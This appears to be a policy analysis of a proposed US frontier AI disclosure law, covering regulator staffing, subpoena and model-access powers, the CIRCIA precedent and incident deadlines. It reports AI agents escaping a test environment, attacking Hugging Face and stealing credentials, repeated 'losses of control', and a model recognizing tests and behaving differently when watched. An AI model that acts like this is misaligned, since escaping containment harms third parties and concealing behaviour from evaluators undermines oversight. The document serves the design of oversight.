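A disclosure law would add many tasks that CAISI has never done. Its staff would have to write binding rules and defend them in court, receive incident reports at any hour, assemble evidence that a Justice Department lawyer could use, and carry out inspections if Congress allowed them. Under the House text of the FRONTIER Act, the office would also have to settle disputes over redactions in assessment reports within 30 days and decide which IVOs deserve a license. Licensing would be especially demanding because the office would have to find every part of an applicant's plan adequate.

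### How many people would it take to read the reports?

Under the FRONTIER Act, each very large developer would generate at least ten scheduled filings a year: four summaries of internal-use risk, two IVO assessment reports, two responses to those assessments, one compliance audit and one registration statement. If there were eight such developers, such as the six companies that signed the White House Accord plus Microsoft and Amazon, they would generate at least 80 scheduled filings a year. The office would have to determine whether each company meets the bill's tests.

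Suppose also that each company released six new or substantially modified models and reported five incidents a year. The hours below are guesses at the combined time of everyone who would work on a document, including technical, legal and security staff.

| Document | Number a year | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal-use summaries | 32 | 60 | 1,920 |
| IVO assessment reports | 16 | 200 | 3,200 |
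| Developers' responses | 16 | 40 | 640 |
| Compliance audits | 8 | 120 | 960 |
| Registration statements | 8 | 10 | 80 |
| Transparency reports | 48 | 40 | 1,920 |
| Incident reports | 40 | 80 | 3,200 |
| Total | 168 | | 11,920 |

Eight people could do the work if each had 1,500 hours a year for it after leave, training and meetings. The legal minimum would be lower, because the bill explicitly requires review of only incident reports and internal-use summaries. That would take 5,120 hours, or between three and four people. Even at its present size, CAISI could probably manage that, although it would have to neglect some of its testing.

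The estimate depends heavily on what counts as an incident. If OpenAI had to report each of the 80 or more losses of control that California's attorney general says it has admitted, and each report took the office 80 hours, OpenAI alone would create enough work for more than four people. If all eight companies filed 80 reports a year, the office would need 34 people for incidents alone. With a broad definition, the government would learn much more about what is going wrong, but an office that planned for 40 reports and received 640 would fall behind within weeks. The office could reduce its workload by accepting a short form for minor incidents and fully reviewing only the serious ones.

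### Would $100 million be enough?

Reading reports is the least expensive part of the job, and eight careful readers might never notice a false one. The table below adds the staff needed to check claims and act on violations, again using rough assumptions.

| Job | Assumption | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the filings | 11,920 hours a year | 8 |
| Incident desk | One person on duty at all times | 5 |
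| Testing models to check developers' claims | Two tests per developer a year, 1,600 hours each | 17 |
| Licensing IVOs | Five applications a year, 800 hours each | 3 |
| Lawyers | Rules, redaction disputes and case files | 10 |
| Managers, security and records staff | | 10 |
| Total | | 53 |

At $300,000 each, the 53 people would cost about $16 million a year. If CAISI hired them and kept spending its current $10 million on its existing work, it would need about $26 million before buying any extra computing. The $20 million in H.R. 9363 would not cover that. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the $20 million would let CAISI do what it does now "maybe a little bit better".

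With $100 million, the center would have about $74 million left for computing, secure facilities and more testers. Based on the British figures, a testing program as large as Britain's would cost $80 million to $90 million, and the 36 people in the table who don't test models would add about $11 million, for a total of $91 million to $101 million. This estimate matches Obernolte's figure partly by luck, because different assumptions could easily move it by tens of millions of dollars. But his figure looks about right for an office that tests models seriously and also regulates, and far too high for one that only reads what companies send it.

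The timing of the funding may be a bigger problem than the amount. A center whose budget grew from $10 million to $100 million in one year would struggle to hire fast enough and might hand much of the work to contractors. The draft's authorization also ended after 2029, which could discourage people from leaving secure jobs to join. A gradual increase over three or four years, under an authorization with no end date, would probably be more useful.

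Congress would also have to decide which office gets the money. If it passed both the FRONTIER Act and H.R. 9363 in their current form, the new under secretary's staff would receive developers' claims, but the people who could test them would work at CAISI, which would have $20 million a year. According to Transformer, H.R. 9363 calls for a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and whether it needs more authority and funding.

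### Paying for the office and finding the people

Fees could easily cover the $16 million cost. Eight developers sharing it equally would pay $2 million each. That is about 0.06% of the bill's spending threshold for a very large developer, which works out to about $3.3 billion a year. Congress could extend the FRONTIER Act's registration fees to the rest of the work, as New York and Illinois have done.

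The usual objection to fees is that an agency funded by an industry may come to treat it as a customer. With only eight companies paying, losing one would also cause a budget shortfall. Congress could reduce both problems by setting the fees in law, so that officials never have to negotiate them, and by dividing the full cost among whichever companies qualify each year.

More funding alone won't attract enough experts. The standard federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000 a year, and AI companies often pay senior researchers several times that. Kratsios told the House hearing that people who can test models could easily earn more in the private sector. One answer is special pay for technical experts, which the June draft allowed. H.R. 9363 provides for "critical technical experts" but caps their number, and Obernolte withdrew an amendment to remove the cap. In the Senate, the Future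 of AI Innovation Act would give agencies more authority to hire AI specialists, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*.

Special pay has limits because Congress is unlikely to approve salaries close to those at OpenAI, and paying some employees much more than colleagues who do similar work can cause resentment. A higher salary also wouldn't have helped Burns. The people best qualified to read a frontier developer's safety report have often worked for one, and if the White House treats that as a reason to remove them, the center will lose candidates it can't replace by paying more.

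Borrowed staff could fill some of the gap more quickly. Kratsios wants talented people to come for "tours of duty". Rep. Vince Fong, a California Republican, has proposed a pilot program at the cybersecurity agency CISA that would bring in specialists from national laboratories, universities and private companies, according to Executive Gov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. CAISI could run a similar program.

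An engineer on loan from an AI company could read a rival's confidential account of an unreleased model and then go back to work on a competing one. The Senate bill would require oversight and audits of temporary fellows, but the engineer would still know what the filing said. It would be safer to let company employees help design tests, and to let only permanent staff and people borrowed from national laboratories or universities read the filings. Even then, an enforcement case can last longer than a two-year assignment, so the person who first noticed a false statement may have left by the time a judge hears the case.

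## What could the agency compel a developer to hand over?

Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, the Under Secretary could compel very little beyond the documents that the bill requires developers and their assessors to produce. The office could not subpoena a company's records, question its engineers under oath, enter its buildings or test its models. Even with enough staff to read every filing, it would have to trust most of what it read or rely on private parties to check it. Many federal agencies have stronger powers, and Congress could copy the statutes that grant them.

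### From a request to an inspection

The table lists six ways for a government to get information from a company, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Tool | Who issues it | How a company contests it | What happens if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Any official | It declines | Nothing, though a knowingly false answer is a crime |
| Information order | An agency with specific authority, such as the FTC | Petitions the agency, then argues its case in court | A court can order it to answer; some laws add daily penalties |
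| Administrative subpoena | An agency official | Petitions the agency, then argues its case in court | A court can order it to comply, then hold it in contempt |
| Sworn testimony | An agency official, usually by subpoena | Objects to the scope or claims a legal privilege | Same as for a subpoena; lying is perjury |
| Entry to premises | Agency inspectors, usually with a judge's warrant | Turns inspectors away until they have a warrant, then challenges the warrant | A court can hold it in contempt or authorize forced entry |
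| Direct model access | The European Commission; no U.S. agency has a general power | Negotiates, then challenges any fine in the EU's courts | The Commission can fine it |

CAISI's testing agreements and President Trump's June executive order both rely on requests. Developers can grant broad access when they see an advantage in it. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company would give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with desks, badges and company laptops. Sam Altman quickly made the same commitment for OpenAI, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. Evaluators with that access could see more than most government inspectors do. But a company that offers access voluntarily can withdraw it, perhaps just after evaluators find something embarrassing.

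Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the commission order companies to answer written questions, under oath if it wishes, even if it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, asking how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions. An AI administrator could use the same kind of information order to ask every large developer how often its agents had escaped a test environment in the past year. The FTC often sends these orders to nine companies or fewer, because asking ten or more the same questions generally requires clearance from the White House budget office.

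A company that ignores a 6(b) order risks a court order to answer it. Starting 30 days after a formal notice of default, it also owes a penalty of about $700 a day, or roughly $250,000 a year. That is small enough that a frontier developer might choose to pay it to keep information secret.

An information order produces the company's own account, which its lawyers will have edited. A subpoena can produce the emails and logs behind that account. In consumer protection cases, the FTC uses a type of subpoena called a civil investigative demand (CID), which can require documents, written answers and testimony. In July 2023, it sent OpenAI a 20-page CID asking about the company's data security and false statements ChatGPT had made about people.

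After the commission authorizes an investigation, a commissioner signs the civil investigative demand. The company's lawyers then negotiate its scope with FTC staff, which resolves most disputes. If they can't agree, the company can petition the commission to limit or cancel the demand, normally within 20 days of receiving it. If the commission refuses and the company still won't comply, the FTC has to ask a federal judge to order compliance. The company risks contempt only if it defies that order, and the fines can then grow until it obeys.

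Judges usually side with the agency, but a determined company can delay compliance for years. In 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sent a civil investigative demand to Seila Law, a California law firm, which argued that the bureau's structure was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court agreed in 2020, but an appeals court enforced the demand that December, nearly four years after the bureau had issued it. A developer could cause a similar delay by challenging the Under Secretary's appointment. A company can also comply slowly without going to court, as California's attorney general says OpenAI did after his September subpoena.

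Testimony helps when the records are incomplete. A log may show that a monitoring alert went off at 2 a.m., but an engineer can say who saw it and why nobody stopped the model. Rep. Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, would go further by requiring AI executives to certify their companies' safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). She has outlined the plan but has not introduced it as a bill.

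Companies will often claim that an internal investigation is confidential because lawyers ordered it, but courts don't always accept that claim. After Capital One's 2019 data breach, a federal court made the bank give customers who were suing it a security firm's report on the breach, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without the prospect of a lawsuit.

Inspecting sites is less useful for regulating AI than for regulating chemical plants, because an inspector in a data center would mostly see identical servers. But a visit could confirm that the room holding a model's weights has the locks and access controls the company promised in its framework, and an unannounced visit could stop staff from deleting records.

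### Which kind of model access tests which claim?

"Model access" can mean anything from typing questions into a chatbot to copying the entire system. The levels below also include records, because an official can't tell from the model alone how the company tested it.

| Access | What officials could do | Disclosures it could test | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Send prompts to the model with its normal safeguards | Supported languages, restrictions, claims that the model refuses dangerous requests | Abilities that the safeguards hide |
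| A version without safeguards | Test a model that doesn't refuse, with outside filters turned off | Claims that a model is below a danger threshold | Abilities that appear only after more training |
| Weights | Retrain the model, examine its internal workings, run it without the company watching | Claims that safeguards survive tampering or that a model isn't hiding abilities | What the company knew and when |
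| Training and test records | Read computing logs, test results, monitoring alerts and internal messages | Whether the model crossed 10^26 operations, whether promised tests took place, whether an incident went unreported | Dangers that the company never looked for |

Suppose a developer states in its transparency report that its model can't usefully help someone make a pathogen. An official who asks the public version for help gets a refusal, which shows only that the safeguard worked that time. The version without safeguards might answer, and a biologist could then judge whether the answer was useful. If it was, the official could check the test records to see whether the developer had seen similar answers before it published the report, which would help distinguish a poor test from a lie.

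Researchers have argued for several years that querying a model isn't enough to audit it. Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that evaluators who can inspect and retrain a model can find problems that others miss, and can better explain why the model behaves as it does. They also recommended that auditors get the developer's documentation, data and internal test results. Access to the weights has become more useful to evaluators as models have learned to recognize tests. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic reported that suppressing the model's internal signs of this recognition, which can't be done through prompts alone, made it misbehave somewhat more in some tests.

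A disclosure regime depends more on a developer's records than on its model weights. Most violations would be things a company did or failed to do, such as skipping a promised test or hiding an incident, and the weights contain no history of either. Records are also far less dangerous to hold than a working model. If an agency could get only one more power, it should probably ask for the power to subpoena records.

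### What the FRONTIER Act lets officials see

The version before the U.S. House of Representatives gives the Under Secretary some access to material that the public can't see. A developer that redacts a framework or transparency report must send the office an unredacted copy and keep the redacted information for at least five years.

The rules for the yearly compliance audit are unclear about whether the Under Secretary can get an unredacted report. Suppose an auditor finds that a company skipped two tests its framework promised, and the company redacts that passage, saying it describes its "risk-prevention mechanisms". The audit clauses give the Under Secretary and the Attorney General only the redacted report, even on request. But the general clause on redactions seems to entitle the Under Secretary to a full copy of anything a developer publishes with redactions, including the audit report.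 The company would argue that the specific clause overrides the general one. On either reading, the company need only send the redacted version to the Attorney General, who would bring any lawsuit.

The formal right to see IVO assessments is stronger. On request, the developer and the IVO must give the Under Secretary and the Attorney General the unredacted report and its supporting materials. But the sponsors left this duty off the list of those that carry a civil penalty. If a developer refused, the Attorney General could ask a judge to order compliance but could not seek a fine. The duty to keep the materials for five years isn't on the list either. An IVO that refused a request could lose its license.

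The Under Secretary could get more by combining two powers. The office can order an extra assessment of a very large developer, in which the IVO may examine unredacted records, interview staff and inspect systems. A company that denies the IVO this access can be fined up to $1 million a day. The Under Secretary could then request the IVO's supporting materials. Together, these powers are the closest the bill comes to a subpoena, but they cover only very large developers, and the office would depend on the IVO to ask the right questions. "Supporting materials" probably wouldn't include the model itself.

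Even under the emergency powers in section 8, no clause requires a developer to provide its model for a technical assessment. The Secretary of Commerce must still do that assessment before making the finding that a final order requires, if the Secretary has published relevant testing methods. At a hearing, the Secretary might therefore have to defend the order with only the company's own filings and an IVO's report.

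Section 8 does give the Secretary some leverage. An order can restrict a model until specified safeguards are in place, and it must state the conditions for lifting the restriction. The Secretary could make a government test one of those conditions, and a company losing revenue every day would probably agree quickly. But the Secretary can use this leverage only after deciding, at least provisionally, that a catastrophe is imminent, so it would not help with checking an ordinary transparency report.

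The bill would also prevent states from filling gaps in the agency's powers by preempting state requirements that a developer provide access to models, weights, training data or source code for an outside assessment. State laws that don't single out AI developers would remain in force, so California's attorney general could probably still issue subpoenas under the state's consumer protection law.

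A short amendment could let the Under Secretary order written answers, subpoena records and witnesses from any frontier developer, and test a model on the developer's computers. The federal cyber incident law already lets the government use subpoenas to enforce its requests for information. Commerce's export control investigators can issue subpoenas too, but only to enforce export controls.

### Stronger access in Europe and at the NSA

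The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission much more power over general-purpose models. Under Article 91, the Commission can order a developer to provide documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that information isn't enough, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article doesn't mention weights, so a developer might argue that a well-equipped interface is enough.

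A developer that refuses, or supplies misleading information, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million. The company can challenge the fine in the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The Act set August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers over these models. The European system gives officials strong access to models, but it is weaker than an ordinary American investigation in other ways, because Articles 91 and 92 don't let officials enter a company's offices or question staff under oath.

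Under Gottheimer and Lawler's American AI Security Act, the NSA would get access to a covered model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, according to MeriTalk. The company would want to cooperate because it couldn't normally release the model until the review was over. New Jersey 101.5 describes the NSA's access as "full access", but the bill's drafters would need to specify whether that includes the model's weights and a version without safeguards.

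The 30-day deadline could undermine this arrangement, because the company is allowed to release the model if the review isn't finished in time. A developer could use up most of the 30 days by handing over a poorly documented model on day one and its test records on day 25, so the 30 days should start only when the NSA has everything it needs. Because a planned release triggers the review, the arrangement would not help the government examine a dangerous model that a company used only internally.

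### How far do the Fourth Amendment and trade secrets protect developers?

The Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches, puts few limits on subpoenas for business records. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), a case about reports the FTC had ordered from salt producers, the Supreme Court required only that a demand be within the agency's authority, reasonably specific and relevant. The Court said an agency may investigate "even just because it wants assurance" that a company is obeying the law. A demand for all of a developer's test results on a particular model would easily meet this standard, but one for every message its employees had ever sent probably wouldn't.

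A developer must be able to get a neutral review of the agency's demand before it faces a penalty for refusing. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that made hotels show their guest registers to police on the spot or risk criminal punishment. A law that fined developers for not handing over logs immediately, with no chance to object, would have the same defect.

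Inspectors usually need a warrant to enter a company's premises. After a plumbing and electrical company in Idaho turned away a workplace safety inspector, the Supreme Court held in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that the company could insist on a warrant. Inspectors can get one without evidence of a crime by showing that they chose the site under a reasonable, neutral plan, such as visiting every developer once a year.

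The Court makes an exception to the warrant requirement for closely regulated industries, such as gun dealing, mining and, under *New York v. Burger* (1987), car dismantling. The government must have a substantial interest that requires warrantless inspections, and the law must limit when and how officials carry them out. In *Patel*, the Court noted that it had put only four industries in this category, so a judge would probably hesitate to add AI development on the basis of a new disclosure law. Congress should therefore write a warrant procedure into any inspection power.

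Customers may have their own rights over records of their conversations. Lau and colleagues reported that in June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Chatrie v. United States* that police had carried out a search by making Google turn over location data for phones near a crime scene. A regulator studying how people had misused a model could avoid much of this uncertainty by asking for logs without names or account details.

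Trade secrets don't generally exempt a company from a valid demand, but they limit what the government can do with the information. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a pesticide maker's health and safety data could be property under the Constitution. The company might be owed compensation if the government had promised to keep the data secret and then disclosed it, but not if the company had submitted the data knowing that officials might disclose it. Congress should therefore say from the start when the government may publish what it collects, because a broad promise of secrecy would be expensive to break later.

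The FRONTIER Act exempts IVO reports and their supporting materials from the Freedom of Information Act, but not incident reports or internal-use summaries. Officials could probably withhold much of that material under the existing exemption for confidential business information. Still, without a clear rule, a developer's lawyers have another reason to keep the reports short.

### Can a company refuse on free speech grounds?

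Developers can also argue that a disclosure law violates the First Amendment by forcing them to speak. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their services if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. A list of the tests a developer ran and their results fits that description well.

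Requiring developers to give an opinion is riskier. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), it reached a similar conclusion about a law that made online businesses assess whether their products might expose children to harmful material. The court treated those assessments as compelled speech even though the companies would have given them to the state rather than published them.

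A developer could raise much the same objection to summarizing the catastrophic risks from its internal use of AI, since writing the summary requires a judgment about harm. The government would answer that helping someone make nerve gas isn't a contested political idea in the way that hate speech is. The government's argument seems better, but the appeals courts have left enough room for a developer to sue. xAI raised both free speech and trade secret claims when it sued California in December 2025 over the state's requirement to publish summaries of training data.

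Subpoenas are safer on this point because they usually cover documents that already exist. If a court blocked part of a disclosure law, an agency with subpoena power could still get the test results and incident logs, although the public might not see them.

### Should the government hold the weights?

Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, including any dangerous abilities, and can remove its safeguards. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes per parameter, takes up about two terabytes and would fit on a portable drive.

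Commerce would be a poor place to keep a collection of the most capable American models, because federal agencies have lost sensitive material before. Hackers linked to China read the Commerce Secretary's email in the 2023 Microsoft breach that the Cyber Safety Review Board investigated. The NSA is better defended, but attackers used one of its leaked hacking tools in the 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals.

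Model weights aren't necessarily safe with the companies either. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin says it is "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is stealing weights from American developers, which would give it more access to the models than the US government has. Even if he is right, another copy in a government building would give thieves another target.

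For most purposes, officials could test the model without taking it away. They could work in a locked room at the company, on computers that hold the weights but have no internet connection, and leave with only their results. To keep the company from watching the tests, officials could control the room and the computers' logs during the visit. To detect whether the company had substituted a safer model, they could record a digital fingerprint of the file they tested, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights, and later check it against the version the company released.

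Classified tests are harder to run on a company's premises. The NSA wouldn't want to enter its most sensitive hacking problems into a company's computer, and the Energy Department couldn't bring nuclear weapons data to an ordinary office. Those tests would need a secure government facility, which Jayapal's outline would require for high-risk systems generally, and the developer would have to send a copy of the model's weights there. Congress could limit such transfers to models that justify a classified test, require officials to delete the weights when they finish, and bar agencies from using the copy for anything else.

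## Is the federal cyber incident law a good template for AI?

Congress could copy useful parts of the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) into an AI law, but not the whole design. CIRCIA combines short deadlines with legal protection for companies that report, and it lets the government press those that don't. But the duty to report can't begin until CISA, the Homeland Security Department's cybersecurity agency, issues a final rule, which was still under White House review in November 2026. Congress also wrote CIRCIA for companies that are attacked, whereas an AI developer may have to report something its own model did.

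### Who has to report, and when

Congress passed CIRCIA after a series of attacks on essential services, most notably the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a major fuel supplier. The law applies to 16 "critical infrastructure" sectors, including energy, hospitals, banking and information technology. Under CISA's draft rule, a company in one of these sectors would have to report incidents unless it counted as a small business. Some organizations, such as certain hospitals and defense contractors, would have to report whatever their size.

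A covered company must report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. According to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), an incident can be substantial because of a major loss of data or access, a serious effect on safety, a significant disruption to operations, or a serious breach through a supplier.

The 72 hours start when the company "reasonably believes" that such an incident has occurred, which may be long after the attack. If hackers enter a water company's network in January and its staff discover them on 1 March, the report is due on 4 March. CISA wrote in its draft that the initial analysis should usually take hours rather than days, so a company couldn't put off the deadline by investigating slowly. The company must also update its report when it learns something substantially new.

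In return, CIRCIA protects the report. Federal and state agencies generally can't use information they got solely from the report to regulate or punish the company. Nobody can sue the company for filing it or use it as evidence in a trial, and it is exempt from public records requests. These protections don't cover the underlying facts, so a customer could still sue over stolen data and demand the company's server logs, and a regulator could open its own investigation.

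### What happens to a company that stays silent

Suppose ransomware locks a hospital company's patient records on 1 March. The company's security staff realize that day that the attack is serious, but the company misses the 4 March deadline and tells CISA nothing.

On 10 March, CISA officials read in a local newspaper that the hospitals have canceled operations. That gives them reason to believe the company has failed to report an incident, so they send it a request for information. If they don't get an adequate answer within 72 hours, CISA's director can issue a subpoena on 13 March. The director can't delegate that decision.

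If the company ignores the subpoena, the director can refer the matter to the Attorney General, who can ask a federal district court to enforce it. The court can punish noncompliance as contempt.

A company that waits for a subpoena would also lose legal protection. Under the draft rule, an answer to the first request would get the same protection as a report, but an answer to a subpoena would not, and CISA could give the subpoenaed information to prosecutors or regulators. A company that has missed the deadline therefore still has a good reason to cooperate early.

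Emil Sayegh, the chief executive of the security company CyberSheath, said CIRCIA would turn CISA into "a meaningful enforcement authority", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026). That seems a little generous, because CIRCIA sets no fine for a late or missing report. The FRONTIER Act has nearly the opposite design, with a maximum penalty of $1 million a day but no power for the Under Secretary to subpoena a silent developer. The nearest substitute would be ordering an outside assessment and requesting the materials behind it, which works only for very large developers. An AI law could easily include both fines and subpoenas.

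### Why is the rule so late?

Congress gave CISA two years to propose a rule and another 18 months to finish it. CISA published its proposal on 4 April 2024, about three weeks late. It estimated that the rule would affect 316,244 entities, a figure PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure* (2026) repeats. It expected those entities to file about 210,500 reports through 2033, or roughly 26,000 a year if reporting had begun in 2026. CISA put the total cost at $2.6 billion, with industry paying $1.4 billion and the federal government paying the rest.

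Companies objected to the rule's scope and said the broad definition of an incident would flood CISA with reports of minor problems. They also worried about handing over sensitive information, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026).

The other main complaint was duplicate reporting. About 72,000 of the companies CISA expected to cover, or almost a quarter, are defense contractors that already report cyber incidents to the Defense Department. CIRCIA lets a company report to another agency instead, but only if that agency collects substantially similar information and has a sharing agreement with CISA. By June 2026 officials had given few details about their progress on those agreements, according to Federal News Network's *CISA revives push toward long-awaited cyber incident reporting rules* (2026).

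Rep. Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, called the draft "not good" and said he was glad the administration had delayed it. He had wanted CIRCIA to replace other reporting rules rather than add one more. House appropriators, however, worried about the delay and urged CISA to finish promptly.

CISA missed its October 2025 legal deadline for finalizing the cyber incident reporting regulations. It then aimed for May 2026 and planned public meetings for March and April, but a lapse in Homeland Security funding forced it to postpone the meetings. More than 1,200 people took part when CISA held them in June, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026). CISA also missed its September 2026 target.

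CISA sent the final CIRCIA rule to the White House's regulatory review office on 1 October, and it was still there on 11 November (MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White*, 2026). National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said "a lot of attention" had gone into making the rule fit existing requirements (Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026). National Law Review expects the rule to take effect in early 2027, almost five years after Congress passed the law.

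### What the delay implies for a 180-day deadline

CISA took 751 days to propose its rule and 1,661 days to send the final version to the White House. The FRONTIER Act would give a new office 180 days to issue three sets of final regulations.

The comparison is somewhat unfair. An AI office would deal with a handful of companies rather than 316,000, and few existing federal rules would overlap with its own. It might also avoid a change of administration or a funding lapse partway through its work. But CISA started with advantages the Under Secretary wouldn't have, including existing staff and years of experience with voluntary reports. CISA's later troubles also show that events elsewhere in government can disrupt a rule. As of a November hearing, the agency had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA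 Hiring Push* (2026).

Even a simple rule would be hard to finish by the deadline. The White House can take up to 90 days to review a significant regulation, and it normally reviews both the draft and the final version. Agencies often allow 60 days for public comments on a complicated proposal. Those steps could take 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule or respond to the comments.

The FRONTIER Act avoids CIRCIA's worst mistake, which was leaving the details of a reportable incident to CISA. As a result, CIRCIA's duty to report has had to wait for CISA's rule. The FRONTIER Act itself lists the reportable incidents and sets the reporting deadline. A late regulation would leave terms such as "loss of control" unclear, but it wouldn't necessarily stop companies from reporting.

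Developers must report through a mechanism that the Under Secretary has 180 days to create. If it isn't ready in time, a developer could argue that it had no way to comply. Congress could solve this by adding a sentence that tells developers to use CISA's existing portal in the meantime. CISA updated the portal's voluntary form on 9 November without waiting for the CIRCIA rule, which shows that a government office can collect better reports before it finishes a regulation.

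Twelve to 18 months would be more realistic for the detailed rules. Congress could also let the office issue temporary rules immediately and take comments afterward. If Congress displaces state laws, it should keep the state reporting duties in force until the federal system works. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) critiqued OpenAI's June proposal for a federal law and warned that Congress could displace state laws years before their replacement can function. CIRCIA's history makes that warning credible.

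### Which AI incidents would count?

The June discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act gave developers 15 days to report an incident. The FRONTIER Act cut this to 72 hours after they reasonably believe one has occurred, and gave them 24 hours to tell law enforcement about an imminent danger to people. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the bill's four kinds of incident don't require any harm.

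The June framework behind Anthropic's draft bill would keep the 15-day deadline (Anthropic, 2026). Loss of control would be reportable only if it caused death or bodily injury, as in California. Theft of model weights would be reportable even without injury, which goes further than California. The FRONTIER Act goes further still by requiring a report if an intruder merely gains access to the weights.

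OpenAI's June blueprint would cover incidents involving "deployed models", a phrase that could exclude models a company uses only internally. A draft bill from Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents, according to Collab365's *US lawmaker proposes mandatory reporting for serious AI safety failures*. Commerce would then have 48 hours to alert Congress to the most serious cases.

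A short deadline gives officials a chance to help while an incident is still happening, but the first report will often be wrong or incomplete. Allowing more time improves the report, but it may then arrive too late to be useful. The obvious compromise is to require a brief notice within 72 hours and a full account a few weeks later. CIRCIA comes close to this by requiring updates. The FRONTIER Act lets a developer amend its report but doesn't clearly require it to.

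Lawmakers could also vary the deadline by type of incident. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models allows two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for some other serious harms. This sets the shortest deadlines where quick action could limit the damage. But a company would have to classify an incident before it knew when the report was due, and it might choose the category with the longest deadline.

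### The Hugging Face attack under each rule

The July attack on Hugging Face shows how much these choices matter. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI resumed a series of cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. Agents from those evaluations then got into Hugging Face's systems and stole cloud credentials. The table lists what happened at each company separately.

| Step | Hugging Face, the victim | OpenAI, the developer |
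|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Attack from 11 July to about 13 July | Agents active on the open internet for several days |
| Discovery | During the attack | 19 July for the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems; 20 July for the link to Hugging Face |
| Notice to government | Told law enforcement by 16 July | Unclear |
| Public disclosure | 16 July | 21 July |

When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, it didn't know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask about the attack, apparently without realizing that its own agents had carried it out. On 19 July, OpenAI found that agents had attacked Artifactory, a system that stores software packages, inside its own network. The next day, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials. Hugging Face had already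 done so, and OpenAI then understood that the two companies were investigating the same incident (Willison 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

The next table applies each rule to these dates. It assumes that the rule was in force, its reporting channel was open, and OpenAI had enough information to form a reasonable belief on either 19 or 20 July.

| Rule | Would the attack count? | Latest date for a report |
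|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA's draft rule | Probably, if Hugging Face was large enough; Hugging Face would report | 16 July, if it recognized the attack by 13 July |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably, as loss of control | 22 or 23 July |
| Moran's draft | Probably, as a safety incident | 26 or 27 July |
| Anthropic's framework | Probably not, because the attack caused no known injuries | 3 or 4 August, if it counted |
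| OpenAI's blueprint | Doubtful, because an internal model drove most of the attack | No fixed deadline in the blueprint |

Even the FRONTIER Act's deadline would have fallen after 21 July, when OpenAI announced its role. A shorter deadline wouldn't have helped much either. OpenAI needed about nine days to recognize what its agents had done, and that delay mattered far more than any delay in reporting.

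The date could be earlier if OpenAI already had evidence. California's attorney general alleges that the company ignored or missed signs of escaped agents in the weeks before the attack. If an employee saw and understood those signs, the 72 hours might have run out before the agents reached Hugging Face. If the signs were only in logs that nobody had read, a court would have to decide whether OpenAI had "learned" facts stored on its computers. Congress could settle this by starting the 72 hours when a reasonably careful developer should have known. That would also encourage companies to watch their agents more closely.

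The FRONTIER Act's definition might not cover the attack, because OpenAI could call it a badly secured test rather than a loss of control. That argument seems weak when agents have broken into another company. But the bill's category for deceptive models wouldn't resolve the question, because it requires a model to deceive its own developer and excludes tests designed to elicit that behavior. In August, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam sought to add language about containing AI systems to the bill (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). A clear definition would cover any model that gets outside its authorized environment, whatever task it was performing.

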